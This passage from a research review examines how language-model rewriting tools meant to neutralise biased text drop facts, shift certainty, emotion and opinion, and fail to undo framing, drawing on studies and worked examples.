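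| Model | All facts still present | Meaning preserved | Author's style unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 32% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama 2 | 16% | 26% | 10% |

The editors found at least some facts missing in 62% to 84% of the chatbots' sentences. T5 looks much better at keeping facts, but it also left far more of the bias in place.

In one original sentence, most state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by opting to accept refugees. GPT-4 wrote that the officials had chosen to accept refugees. "Blind-sided" is loaded, but it also implies that the administration didn't expect the decision, which the rewrite omits. In another case, Llama 2 changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct, but the author hadn't used it, and it may have come from the model's training data.

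Schlicht and colleagues also had the three chatbots grade the rewrites. The chatbots' agreement with the editors ranged from −0.05 to 0.20, little better than chance. The chatbots gave the highest score for keeping the facts, while the editors gave low scores.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's own editors with a preview version of GPT-4 from early 2024, so the result is partly historical. The researchers used four versions of the instructions and gave the model 200 passages that editors had corrected for breaking Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

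GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 changed about 14 words per passage on average, compared with about 4 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it took out. In one case the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", whereas GPT-4 made many other changes as well.

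Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped a little. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%. However, it removed only 67% of the words the editors had removed, down from 77%.

The extra changes weren't all mistakes. In one passage, a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", an even stronger claim, while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat" in one of its versions. GPT-4's wording is probably better for an encyclopedia. But if a browser tool made the same change on the clinic's own website, the clinic would appear to be casting doubt on itself.

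The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers pairs of corrections without saying which came from GPT-4. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and tended to find it more fluent. They said that GPT-4's versions had removed information about 41% of the time, and the editors' versions 40% of the time. So they didn't seem to think that GPT-4's heavier rewrites had lost anything extra, and perhaps nothing important had been lost. But they could see the original next to the rewrite, while a reader using a browser tool normally sees only the rewrite.

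### More neutral, less faithful

The trade-off between neutrality and fidelity also appears with newer models. In *Beyond Similarity*, DeepSeek-V4 rewrote 107 sentences from neutrality disputes on Wikipedia. Without extra guidance, it fixed the fault in 33% of them, and a model judge gave it 4.70 out of 5 for preserving the content. When the researchers supplied the rules that applied to each sentence, it fixed 68%, but its preservation score fell to 4.13.

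A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern more clearly. The share of sentences it fixed rose from 6.5% to 64.5%, while its preservation score fell from 4.94 to 3.70. It had scored a nearly perfect 4.94 when it fixed almost nothing, so a preservation score is hard to interpret without a separate measure of how much the model neutralised. Liu therefore scores the two separately.

*UnBias-Plus* reports on invented content and needless edits by two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to find and replace biased phrases. The models were tested on 350 news samples, half biased and half unbiased. GPT-4o mini scored the rewrites for fidelity, giving the smaller model 4.09 out of 5 and the larger one 4.18. Fabrication rates were 5.3% for the smaller model and 3.6% for the larger. If these rates apply to each replaced phrase, a page with 30 replacements would contain between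 one and two fabrications on average.

These fidelity scores may be too high. The samples come from the collection of news sentences that Schlicht and colleagues used, and in that study editors graded the same rewrites much lower than the model judges did. The rewriting models and the judge are different here, so the new scores could still be right, but nobody has checked them against editors' grades.

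The results for unbiased text are more worrying. The judge scored how well each model recognised that a sample was unbiased. The larger model averaged 4.16, with a median of 5, but the smaller one averaged 3.44, with a median of 2. Since the maximum score is 5, this is possible only if nearly half the smaller model's samples scored 5 and almost all the others scored 2. The smaller model therefore seems to have handled about half of the unbiased samples well and misjudged the rest.

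The smaller model scored 3.97 out of 5 for avoiding needless edits, compared with 4.44 for the larger model, but it found 85% of the words that annotators had marked as biased, compared with 71%. A more sensitive tool catches more loaded words but also changes more ordinary sentences. If 90 out of 100 sentences on a page are neutral, a tool that wrongly flags half of the neutral ones will flag 45 neutral sentences and at most 10 biased ones.

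### Numbers, names and certainty

A rewrite can lose small details and still score well on overall similarity. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. The rewrites had high cosine similarity to the originals, but they lost some numerals and capitalised terms (a rough proxy for names). Some of these changes will be harmless, since a model might write "three" instead of "3". The size of the loss depended on the model version, so a browser tool could become less faithful when its supplier updates the model, even if the tool's own code stays the same.

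Words that express degrees of certainty are also easy to lose, because the sentence usually reads well without them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that models systematically distort a text's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. Its tests involve scientific and medical communication, where changing "may" to "is" can lead readers to believe more than the evidence supports.

A neutralising tool could make claims too weak as well as too strong. In the test by Schlicht and colleagues, GPT-4 weakened a sentence which said that carrying a firearm gives a person "the ultimate power of force", changing the phrase to "a significant level of potential force". The original may be an exaggeration, but a reader who wants to disagree with it needs to know that the author made it.

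A developer might ask a second model to catch such changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well this works. He changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models to judge whether the meaning was the same. In one version of the test, the rest of the passage was unchanged, and in another, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

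| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, and judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

All four judges were much worse at rejecting the same change when the text around it was also different. A rewriting tool normally changes the surrounding text too, unless it edits only one phrase at a time. Sometimes a judge identified the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek described a shift from "often" to "always" as minor, although "always" rules out exceptions that "often" allows.

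The checklist was a short instruction to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency and cause. It helped a great deal, and a developer could add it with almost no effort. However, Kaliutau did not test it on good paraphrases, so it might also reject many of them.

Gemma 4 31B wrote the audit's reworded passages under an instruction to retain every factual claim and qualification. A review of 24 of these passages found a possible shift in meaning, beyond the planted one, in 20 of them. Some of those shifts may be trivial, but even half that number would be a problem for a tool meant to reword a text without changing its meaning.

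### Voice and emotion

Models also tend to make a writer sound less like a particular person. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The models also tended to remove anecdotes and colloquial remarks.

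The models' general revisions increased both positive and negative emotional language, so editing by a model does not necessarily make a text calmer. Anyone who wants a calmer text has to ask for one and check the result.

In one worrying example, the researchers asked Claude Haiku only to correct a student's grammar. The student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently.

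This study was about helping writers, not neutralising text for readers. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, so the expert may have wanted some of the changes in substance. The feedback can't explain why the grammar edit reversed the student's comparison but kept the conclusion the student had drawn from it.

*From Notepad AI to Social Media* measures changes in emotion on a much larger scale. The researchers used Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, to rewrite about 15,000 texts from each of two collections of social media posts and toxic comments. The model rewrote them in formal, casual, inspirational and humorous styles that imitated the writing tools in Windows Notepad. A separate classifier gave each text one of six emotion labels before and after the rewrite. The label changed for 57% to 76% of the texts, depending on the style and the collection.

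The researchers also propose an Emotion Drift Index, which takes account of how different the two emotions are. Each emotion is a point with three coordinates: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much control the person feels). The index is the average squared distance between the emotions before and after:

> EDI = (1/n) × Σ ‖v(eᵢ) − v(eᵢ′)‖²

Here n is the number of texts, eᵢ is the emotion of an original, eᵢ′ is the emotion of its rewrite, and v gives the coordinates of an emotion. The researchers describe anger as low in valence, high in arousal and medium in dominance, and happiness as high in all three. If low is −1, medium is 0 and high is 1, anger is at (−1, 1, 0) and happiness at (1, 1, 1). A text that changes from anger to happiness scores 2² + 0² + 1², or 5, and a text that stays angry scores 0. With the researchers' own coordinates, the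 averages ranged from about 1.0 to 1.8.

The index reflects how far the emotions moved, which a simple count of changed labels leaves out. On the social media posts, humorous rewrites changed slightly more labels than inspirational ones (63.4% compared with 62.7%) but had a lower index (1.12 compared with 1.40), because the inspirational rewrites moved the emotions further on average.

However, neither figure measures whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The paper says they did, but the experiment compared only emotion labels. A model would get a high index for replacing an angry complaint about a landlord with a cheerful sentence about the weather, and zero for removing an insult from the complaint but leaving it angry. The index also can't record that a rewrite is neutral, because none of the six labels is neutral and the researchers assigned the closest emotion to texts that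 had no clear one.

The results still suggest that a style instruction can change the emotion a text expresses. In the collection of toxic comments, 86% of those originally labelled "anger" were labelled "happiness" after an inspirational rewrite. Readers of those rewrites might avoid some abuse, but they would be badly misled about how the writer felt.

### Rewriting a rewrite

A text may pass through more than one model before someone reads it. For example, a news site might polish an article with one model, and a reader's browser extension might then neutralise it with another. Researchers have studied chains like this, but not with neutral rewriting.

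*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that information becomes distorted as models repeatedly process their own output, mainly in chains of translations. Reducing randomness in the output and giving the model stricter prompts limited the distortion but did not prevent it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a repeatedly processed sentence typically settles into one form or alternates between a few if the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. If the model samples at random, new versions can keep appearing. A sentence that has settled may still be inaccurate, because the model may have lost something on the first pass and then repeated the result.

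The first pass can do the most damage. In the scientific tests in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, most changes in certainty appeared in the first rewrite, while in the medical tests they built up over several. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that rephrased medical notes five times in a row. Other models trained on the notes became steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine details. They stayed about as good at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, probably because those predictions relied more on the general picture.

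An extension can avoid making this worse by storing the original text and starting each rewrite from it instead of from its own earlier output. It can do nothing about changes a model made before the text reached the browser.

### Five kinds of error

Most of the losses in these tests are of five kinds. The blogger's invented sentence can illustrate them: "Only a fool would trust the reckless council, which gutted library funding by 4%." To illustrate a lost quotation, suppose a news story quotes the whole sentence.

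| Error | Faulty rewrite | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped claim | "The council reduced library funding." | The reader can't tell whether the cut was large or small. |
| Added claim | "The council reduced library funding by 4% to balance its budget." | The blogger gave no reason for the cut. |
| Weakened certainty | "The council may have reduced library funding by 4%." | A definite claim becomes a possibility. |
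| Lost quotation | "A blogger criticised the council over library funding." | The reader can't judge what the blogger said. |
| Flattened voice | "Trusting the council is inadvisable, given its 4% reduction in library funding." | The advice and the figure survive, but the angry person has gone. |

A single rewrite can contain several of these errors. Rewrite B, which reported the blogger's distrust, drops one claim, adds another and flattens the voice.

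An added claim is probably the worst of the five, because the reader will attribute it to the author. It is also harder to catch than a missing number or quotation, which simple code can find by comparing the original with the rewrite. Flattened voice is more a matter of degree, since a reader who asks for a neutral version is asking for some flattening.

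## Does a neutral rewrite remove the manipulation?

A rewrite can keep every fact, number and quotation and still push the reader in the same direction as the original. The models that researchers have tested can make a text sound calmer, but they rarely change how it presents its facts. The little evidence about real readers suggests that milder words alone may not change how they react.

Language models can easily make a text sound less persuasive. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, had five models, all now dated, rewrite 200 short texts from sources such as news, debates and online arguments. They scored the results with a model trained on human comparisons of persuasive language. All five models could make a text less persuasive on request, and they tended to do so even when asked only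 to paraphrase it. The role assigned to a model also affected the results. When given the role of a tabloid journalist, Llama 3 typically made its paraphrases more persuasive than the originals.

These scores measure how persuasive a text sounds, not whether it sways anyone. Word choice is also only one way to slant a text.

### Reversing a known frame

Liu's benchmark tests whether a model can undo slant that another model has added to news articles. It uses 60 articles, each 180 to 260 words long and paired with a list of six to ten facts. A model called GLM-5.2 slanted each article for or against someone in it, in three ways and at three strengths, producing 540 slanted versions.

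| Kind of framing | Edits at low, medium and high strength | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 2, 4 and 6 | "Cut" becomes "gutted" |
| Who is shown acting | 1, 2 and 3 | "The council cut the funding" becomes "The funding was cut by the council" |
| Order of information | From one small move to a new opening and a new order throughout | The size of the cut moves from the first sentence to the last |

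The generator logged every edit and had to leave the facts alone.

Liu then tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6. Each model first decided whether an article was slanted, how, and in which direction. It then used that diagnosis to write a neutral version, without seeing the original. The intervention reversal rate is the share of the generator's edits that the rewrite undoes.

All three models scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts. That score is based on matching words and numbers, so some accurate paraphrases may have lowered it. The rewrites undid only 214 of 3,884 edits, or about 5.5%, with rates for the three models between 4.4% and 6.8%.

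| Share of edits undone | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Who is shown acting | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| All edits | 4.4% | 6.8% | 5.4% |

All three models detected loaded words more easily than any other kind of framing, but each model reversed them no more often than it reversed changes to who was shown acting. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to reverse. Stronger framing was easier to reverse than weaker framing, but even at the highest strength no model reversed more than 9% of the edits.

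The models rarely undid the slanted edits, even when they recognised the slant. They correctly identified both its kind and its direction in only 18.9% of cases. In those cases they undid 7.1% of the edits, compared with 4.9% in the others. Strong framing was easier both to recognise and to reverse, which may partly explain this small difference. In one example, DeepSeek correctly identified that the order of an article favoured its subject, but kept the same order in its rewrite.

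Asking the models to reason for longer didn't help consistently. On the most strongly slanted articles, it raised DeepSeek's reversal rate by 0.025, lowered Qwen's by 0.021 and left Kimi's unchanged. Kimi detected frames most often, but it also reported a problem in 75% of the articles that nobody had slanted. A browser tool that relied on Kimi would make unnecessary corrections to a lot of ordinary news.

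These results don't affect a tool's ability to restore the original page, since a stored copy doesn't require a model to undo anything.

### Undoing a frame is not the only way to neutralise it

The reversal rate measures whether a rewrite gets back to the original, but a rewrite can be neutral without doing that. Suppose an article says that a council "cut" library funding, and the generator changes the word to "gutted". Rewriting "gutted" as "reduced" removes the slant. Liu's rules didn't require the exact original wording, so "reduced" should count as a reversal. However, Liu doesn't explain how reversals were identified, and a strict method could miss many good paraphrases.

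The problem is greater for the order of information, since several orders may be equally fair. A model could write a balanced opening that differs from the original, and it would not count as a reversal. The original may also have been slanted, in which case perfect reversal would only restore the publisher's frame. A rewrite could also undo every logged edit but introduce a new slant, and its reversal rate would still be 1.

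The choice of measure probably explains part of the low score. In the test on Wikipedia's neutrality rule, a model judge found that DeepSeek-V4, without extra guidance, had fully fixed 33% of sentences. A related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, undid under 5% of Liu's word-choice edits. The tasks are very different, since one involved single sentences and the other whole articles, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Liu's measure is stricter.

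Strict word matching in the scoring still can't fully explain the result, since DeepSeek left the order of an article unchanged after identifying it as slanted. Many browser tools would be at a further disadvantage because software that rewrites one phrase or sentence at a time can't reorder an article.

Rewriting also cannot supply facts that the writer left out. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French news headlines from 2022 to 2025, measures slanted wording separately from the choice of what to cover. The two only partly coincided across outlets. An outlet with calm headlines may therefore still give a slanted picture of the news, and a tool that softens wording would have little to change.

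### People and models disagree about what remains

In the crime news study, Kuo and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o mini whether any racial or religious bias remained after rewriting. The table shows the share of originally biased paragraphs in which the judges found no remaining bias.

| Prompt | Moderately biased: people | Moderately biased: model | Extremely biased: people | Extremely biased: model |
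|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 84.8% | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

All three prompts significantly reduced the average bias score, whether people or the model did the scoring. But people still found some bias in more than half of the paragraphs that had started out extremely biased, while the model detected some in 14% to 28% of them.

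GPT-4o mini was grading its own rewrites. Its scores for the published paragraphs had matched the majority of human annotators 92.5% of the time, but that agreement didn't carry over to the rewrites. This may be because a model removes the bias it detects, so any bias that remains is more likely to be bias it can't detect. A tool that uses the same model to rewrite a page and check the result will probably overstate its success.

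For the extremely biased paragraphs, human judgements improved most between prompt 1 and prompt 2, which told the model to paraphrase biased quotations. This suggests that people had been reacting partly to the quotations, so the rewrites that looked least biased were also the ones that removed the speakers' exact words. People may also have seen bias in the choice of events reported, which rewording would not fix.

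### Milder words, the same distrust

Asking people whether a text looks biased does not show whether a rewrite changes their response to it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports two experiments that tested for such a change, with predictions and methods registered in advance.

The first had 176 conservative American participants. They read ten opinion headlines, with the short descriptions underneath, from the liberal news channel MSNBC. Feroz and Kunst had chosen the ten that a separate group of 121 conservatives trusted least out of twenty. Participants saw each headline, at random, either in its original form or in a version by OpenAI's o3-mini that replaced emotive words with milder ones. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy the headline was, how fully it told the whole story, and how open they would be to considering its perspective. At the end, they rated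 its bias against conservatives from 0 to 6.

The milder words had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Trust rose by 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so a large benefit is unlikely.

However, a different group of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the milder ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 compared with 63.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Readers may therefore notice an improvement when they compare two texts but respond no differently when they see only one. A person using a browser tool usually sees only one version, so side-by-side ratings can make such a tool look more useful than it is.

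### The rewrite that worked

The second experiment used the same ten headlines, but o3-mini could restructure sentences as well as replace words. The goals were to lower the emotional intensity and to match a conservative style of communication. The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

This time the rewrites made a difference. The next table gives the average change in points for both experiments, alongside the change among simulated readers, or "silicon participants". Feroz and Kunst simulated each reader by giving o3-mini a real participant's profile, including age, gender, race and trust in the media, and asking it to answer as that person.

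| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Open to the perspective | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Biased against own side | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.48 |

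Conservatives accounted for most of the effect on human readers. Their trust rose by 0.37 points and their rating of bias fell by 0.34. Liberals' trust also rose slightly, by 0.16, even though the rewrites had lost their liberal tone. The benefits were greatest among people with little trust in the media, perhaps because their opinion had more room to improve. These effects are small on a seven-point scale, and familiarity with a topic was a much stronger predictor of trust.

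The simulated readers responded strongly to the milder words, which had no effect on real people. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, produced the same error. In the second experiment, the o3-mini simulation's overall effects on trust and openness were similar to those in people, but it overestimated the effects on the other two ratings. Three of the six models also predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. All of these models are now dated, but the newest was no more accurate, and GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings in the second experiment. A developer who tested the first set of rewrites only on simulated readers would have wrongly concluded that they worked.

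The successful rewrites changed more than the tone. In one original, MSNBC called an executive order an "attack on the Civil Rights Act" and "a license to discriminate". The reframed headline described the order as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned a direct accusation into an opinion held by unnamed people. The new description said that the change "could permit" discriminatory practices, so a claim about what the White House was doing became a possibility. It also mentioned an aim of simplifying hiring regulations, which was not in the original headline or description.

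Separate conservative raters compared the originals with the rewrites, and in 38.1% of their judgements they said the reframing had added, removed or changed a factual claim. The figure for the milder wording was 24.0%, which is also high for an edit meant to replace only emotive words. In the same headline, the milder version replaced "attack" with "criticism". Even this arguably changed what had happened, because an executive order is an action and not just speech.

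Feroz and Kunst checked whether differences in meaning explained their results by including each headline's similarity rating in the analysis. The effects hardly changed, but this is weak evidence against that explanation. Each headline had a single rating for both versions, and participants saw a version chosen at random, so including the rating could barely alter the estimated difference between versions, even if changes in meaning had caused all of it. A better check would be whether the headlines that changed most in meaning also gained the most trust, although ten headlines would be too few to give a clear answer.

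It is also unclear whether the reframing worked because the model had more freedom to restructure sentences or because it wrote in a style meant to suit conservatives. The small rise in liberals' trust suggests that the style wasn't the whole explanation. However, a headline written to appeal to conservatives isn't necessarily neutral, and the devices used to make it look less biased, such as the passive constructions the instructions allowed, may introduce another bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists the passive voice among the devices that can slant a text, because "mistakes were made" protects whoever made them.

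Only the second set of rewrites improved trust, and it changed more of what the writer had said than the first set did. The experiments don't show that this trade-off is unavoidable, but the second result isn't evidence that a tool can improve trust merely by softening words.

Higher trust would not in itself show that a rewrite had removed manipulation, because better-disguised manipulation could also raise trust. Feroz and Kunst didn't select headlines for accuracy, and they warn that the same method would make people more receptive to false or misleading content. They recommend checking the facts before reframing anything.

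### Does smoothing remove a warning?

Hostile wording may sway readers, but it also warns them that someone is trying to sway them. If a tool removes the wording and leaves a misleading claim in place, readers may be less likely to question the claim. How serious this is depends on whether the manipulation is in the wording or in the claims. Removing a gratuitous insult from an accurate report removes both the pressure on readers and their need for a warning, but if the writer has invented a source or picked only the convenient figures, a calmer version is still misleading.

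Readers seem to use emotional tone as a sign of bias, but it isn't a very reliable one. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports that the more emotional people found a statement, the more biased they tended to find it. Participants who saw indicators of emotional content rated the statements as more emotional than other participants did, but were no better at detecting bias.

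Emotional intensity gives some indication of whether a message is misleading. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, found that 58.3% of the misleading messages were highly intense, compared with 12.7% of the others. The association was small, at 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this statistic can stay low when one group is much larger than the other. A reader who trusted every message that wasn't highly intense would still often be misled, because more than 40% of the misleading messages fell into that group.

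Misleading claims also tend to combine several techniques. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) classifies 214,646 fact-checked claims from 2019 to 2024. Emotional appeals appeared in 64.7% of them and appeals to authority in 50.2%, so at least 14.9% contained both. False attribution and cherry-picking were among the five most common techniques. A tool could remove the emotion from such a claim and leave the dubious expert or the selected figures in place.

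Softer wording can also favour a particular side. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) studied this with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants judged an action more favourably when its description used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", instead of a disagreeable one, such as "torture", but they considered both descriptions largely truthful. The effect shrank, but didn't disappear, when the description gave more detail. Walker and colleagues point out that a speaker can use such language to sway people while avoiding much of the reputational damage of lying. A model that softens wording could sway readers in the same way without anyone intending it.

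*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment with 38 people. Participants rated the severity of misconduct in short scenarios from 0 to 5. The average was 4.09 with blunt words and 3.61 with softer ones, such as "conceal" instead of "lie". Some of the difference may be justified, since a person can conceal something without lying about it. But this difference in meaning is a problem for a rewriting tool, because replacing "lie" with "conceal" weakens the accusation as well as the emotion.

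None of these experiments tests whether people overlook persuasion after a model has made it less obvious. Modzelewski and colleagues found that subtler persuasion was harder to detect, but their detectors were language models. The effect also appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian, and all four detectors showed it. By contrast, texts in which a model had strengthened the persuasion were about 5% easier to detect than the human originals. Tools that look for manipulation automatically may therefore miss persuasion that another model has made subtler.

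The closest evidence on human readers comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, and 22.3% said they had noticed some kind of steering. When the chatbot tried to conceal the promotion, 14.6% noticed, but the share choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%.

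Concealment therefore made the persuasion both harder to notice and less effective. When a chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. Open promotion raised that share by about 34 percentage points, and concealed promotion raised it by about 14. Concealment thus cut the extra influence by more than half, while the share of people who noticed fell by about a third. This counts against the idea that subtle persuasion must be more dangerous than obvious persuasion, at least when the two have the same goal. However, concealed promotion still worked on many people who did not notice it.

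These percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a browser, because a neutralising tool isn't trying to sell anything and a web page isn't a conversation. A direct test would show some people a misleading passage and others a neutral rewrite of it, then measure how much they believed the claim and whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them. If the rewrite lowered belief, softening would have helped even if fewer people noticed the persuasion. If belief stayed the same or rose, the tool would have removed a useful warning.

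How a tool presents its rewrites probably matters. In Vigil's ordinary mode, readers see the warning before they choose to replace a phrase, but in its automatic mode they may never see the wording that would have made them suspicious. The rewritten text is marked as changed, but readers who need to judge the author also need to know what changed.

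## Do a model's own leanings enter its rewrites?

A model can shift the opinion in a text even when it is instructed to keep the meaning. On many contested topics, the models researchers have tested shift different people's texts in the same direction. One shift may be too small to notice, but a popular tool would repeat it across millions of texts. Nearly all the evidence comes from tools that help writers, so applying it to on-page rewriting is an extrapolation.

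### Edits that move an opinion

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved posts from Twitter (now X) in one task and turned one-sentence arguments into posts in the other. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and Donald Trump. Every model had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

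The researchers gave each text an opinion score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five classifiers each turned the text into an embedding and compared it with the average embeddings of human-written texts on each side. The score was the average of their confidence that the text was in favour, weighted towards the more accurate classifiers. Together, the classifiers sorted about 87% of the human posts and 90% of the arguments correctly. The shift is the rewrite's score minus the original's.

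Because the score measures confidence, a clearer post can get a more extreme score without expressing a stronger opinion. Clarity alone should raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, leaving the average roughly unchanged. But Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, significantly shifted the average score on all six topics in the Twitter data, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models gave broadly similar results, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift.

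These averages leave out rewrites that crossed to the other side of the issue, since a writer would probably reject them. They matter more in a reader-side tool, where there may be nobody to reject them. The table shows how often the score crossed the midpoint for Gemma and for gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour to against |
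|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of these reversals are plain misreadings. For example, Ministral 3 8B turned a sarcastic post about cracking ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", into an earnest warning tagged "#ClimateAction".

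Other shifts may have more to do with tone than with politics. On average, Gemma shifted posts in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is hard to explain by party loyalty. The prompts asked for posts that were improved, more polished or more engaging, and cheerful rewording can make a sneer look like support. A request for neutral wording might not have the same effect. Still, the score seems to partly reflect politics. When the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, its shifts moved in the expected directions, and its lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the stated views became more conservative.

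Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write a statement of belief on each topic and scored the answers. The correlation between these stated opinions and the shifts was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism was a clear exception, because the models wrote favourably of it but tended to shift posts against it. A developer can't tell how a model will edit a text just by asking for its opinion.

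All these edits were for writers, who could read the result before posting it, so applying the findings to reader-side rewriting is an inference. It is reasonable because the researchers' theory covers any software that makes someone's opinion appear different from the one they hold, whether it works for the writer or the reader. But the size of the shift could be quite different if the prompt asks for calm instead of polish.

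### How a small shift can grow

The theory has two parts. The first describes what a rewrite does to an opinion x:

> f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the neutral point, the opinion that the model leaves unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion remains, so a lower m means a stronger pull towards v.

The second part is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of how people influence one another. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their own initial view with the opinions they perceive around them:

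> new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average perceived opinion

The weight λ is a person's stubbornness. The perceived opinions are the ones people really hold, unless a model rewrites them, in which case each one passes through f first.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and v is 0.7. A rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7, which is 0.52. After one round, everyone's opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52, which is 0.516. People then express that slightly higher opinion, and the model raises it again.

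| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion readers perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Eventually | 0.557 | 0.571 |

The drift stops because everyone keeps giving some weight to their initial view. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the final change in the average opinion is the shift from one rewrite multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)). In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so a shift of 0.02 from one rewrite moves the average opinion by about 0.057. If half the weight went to people's initial views, the multiplier would be 0.91, and the average opinion would move slightly less than a single text does.

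A tool that aims for the exact middle can still shift people's views. If v is 0.5 but the population starts at 0.3, it moves to about 0.357 under the same values of m and λ. Choosing a neutral point therefore has consequences, and who should choose it is a separate question.

### What the theory assumes

The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that influence balances out across the network, and that one unchanging model rewrites everything. It also assumes that people take each text at face value, although someone who can see that software has altered a post might give it less weight.

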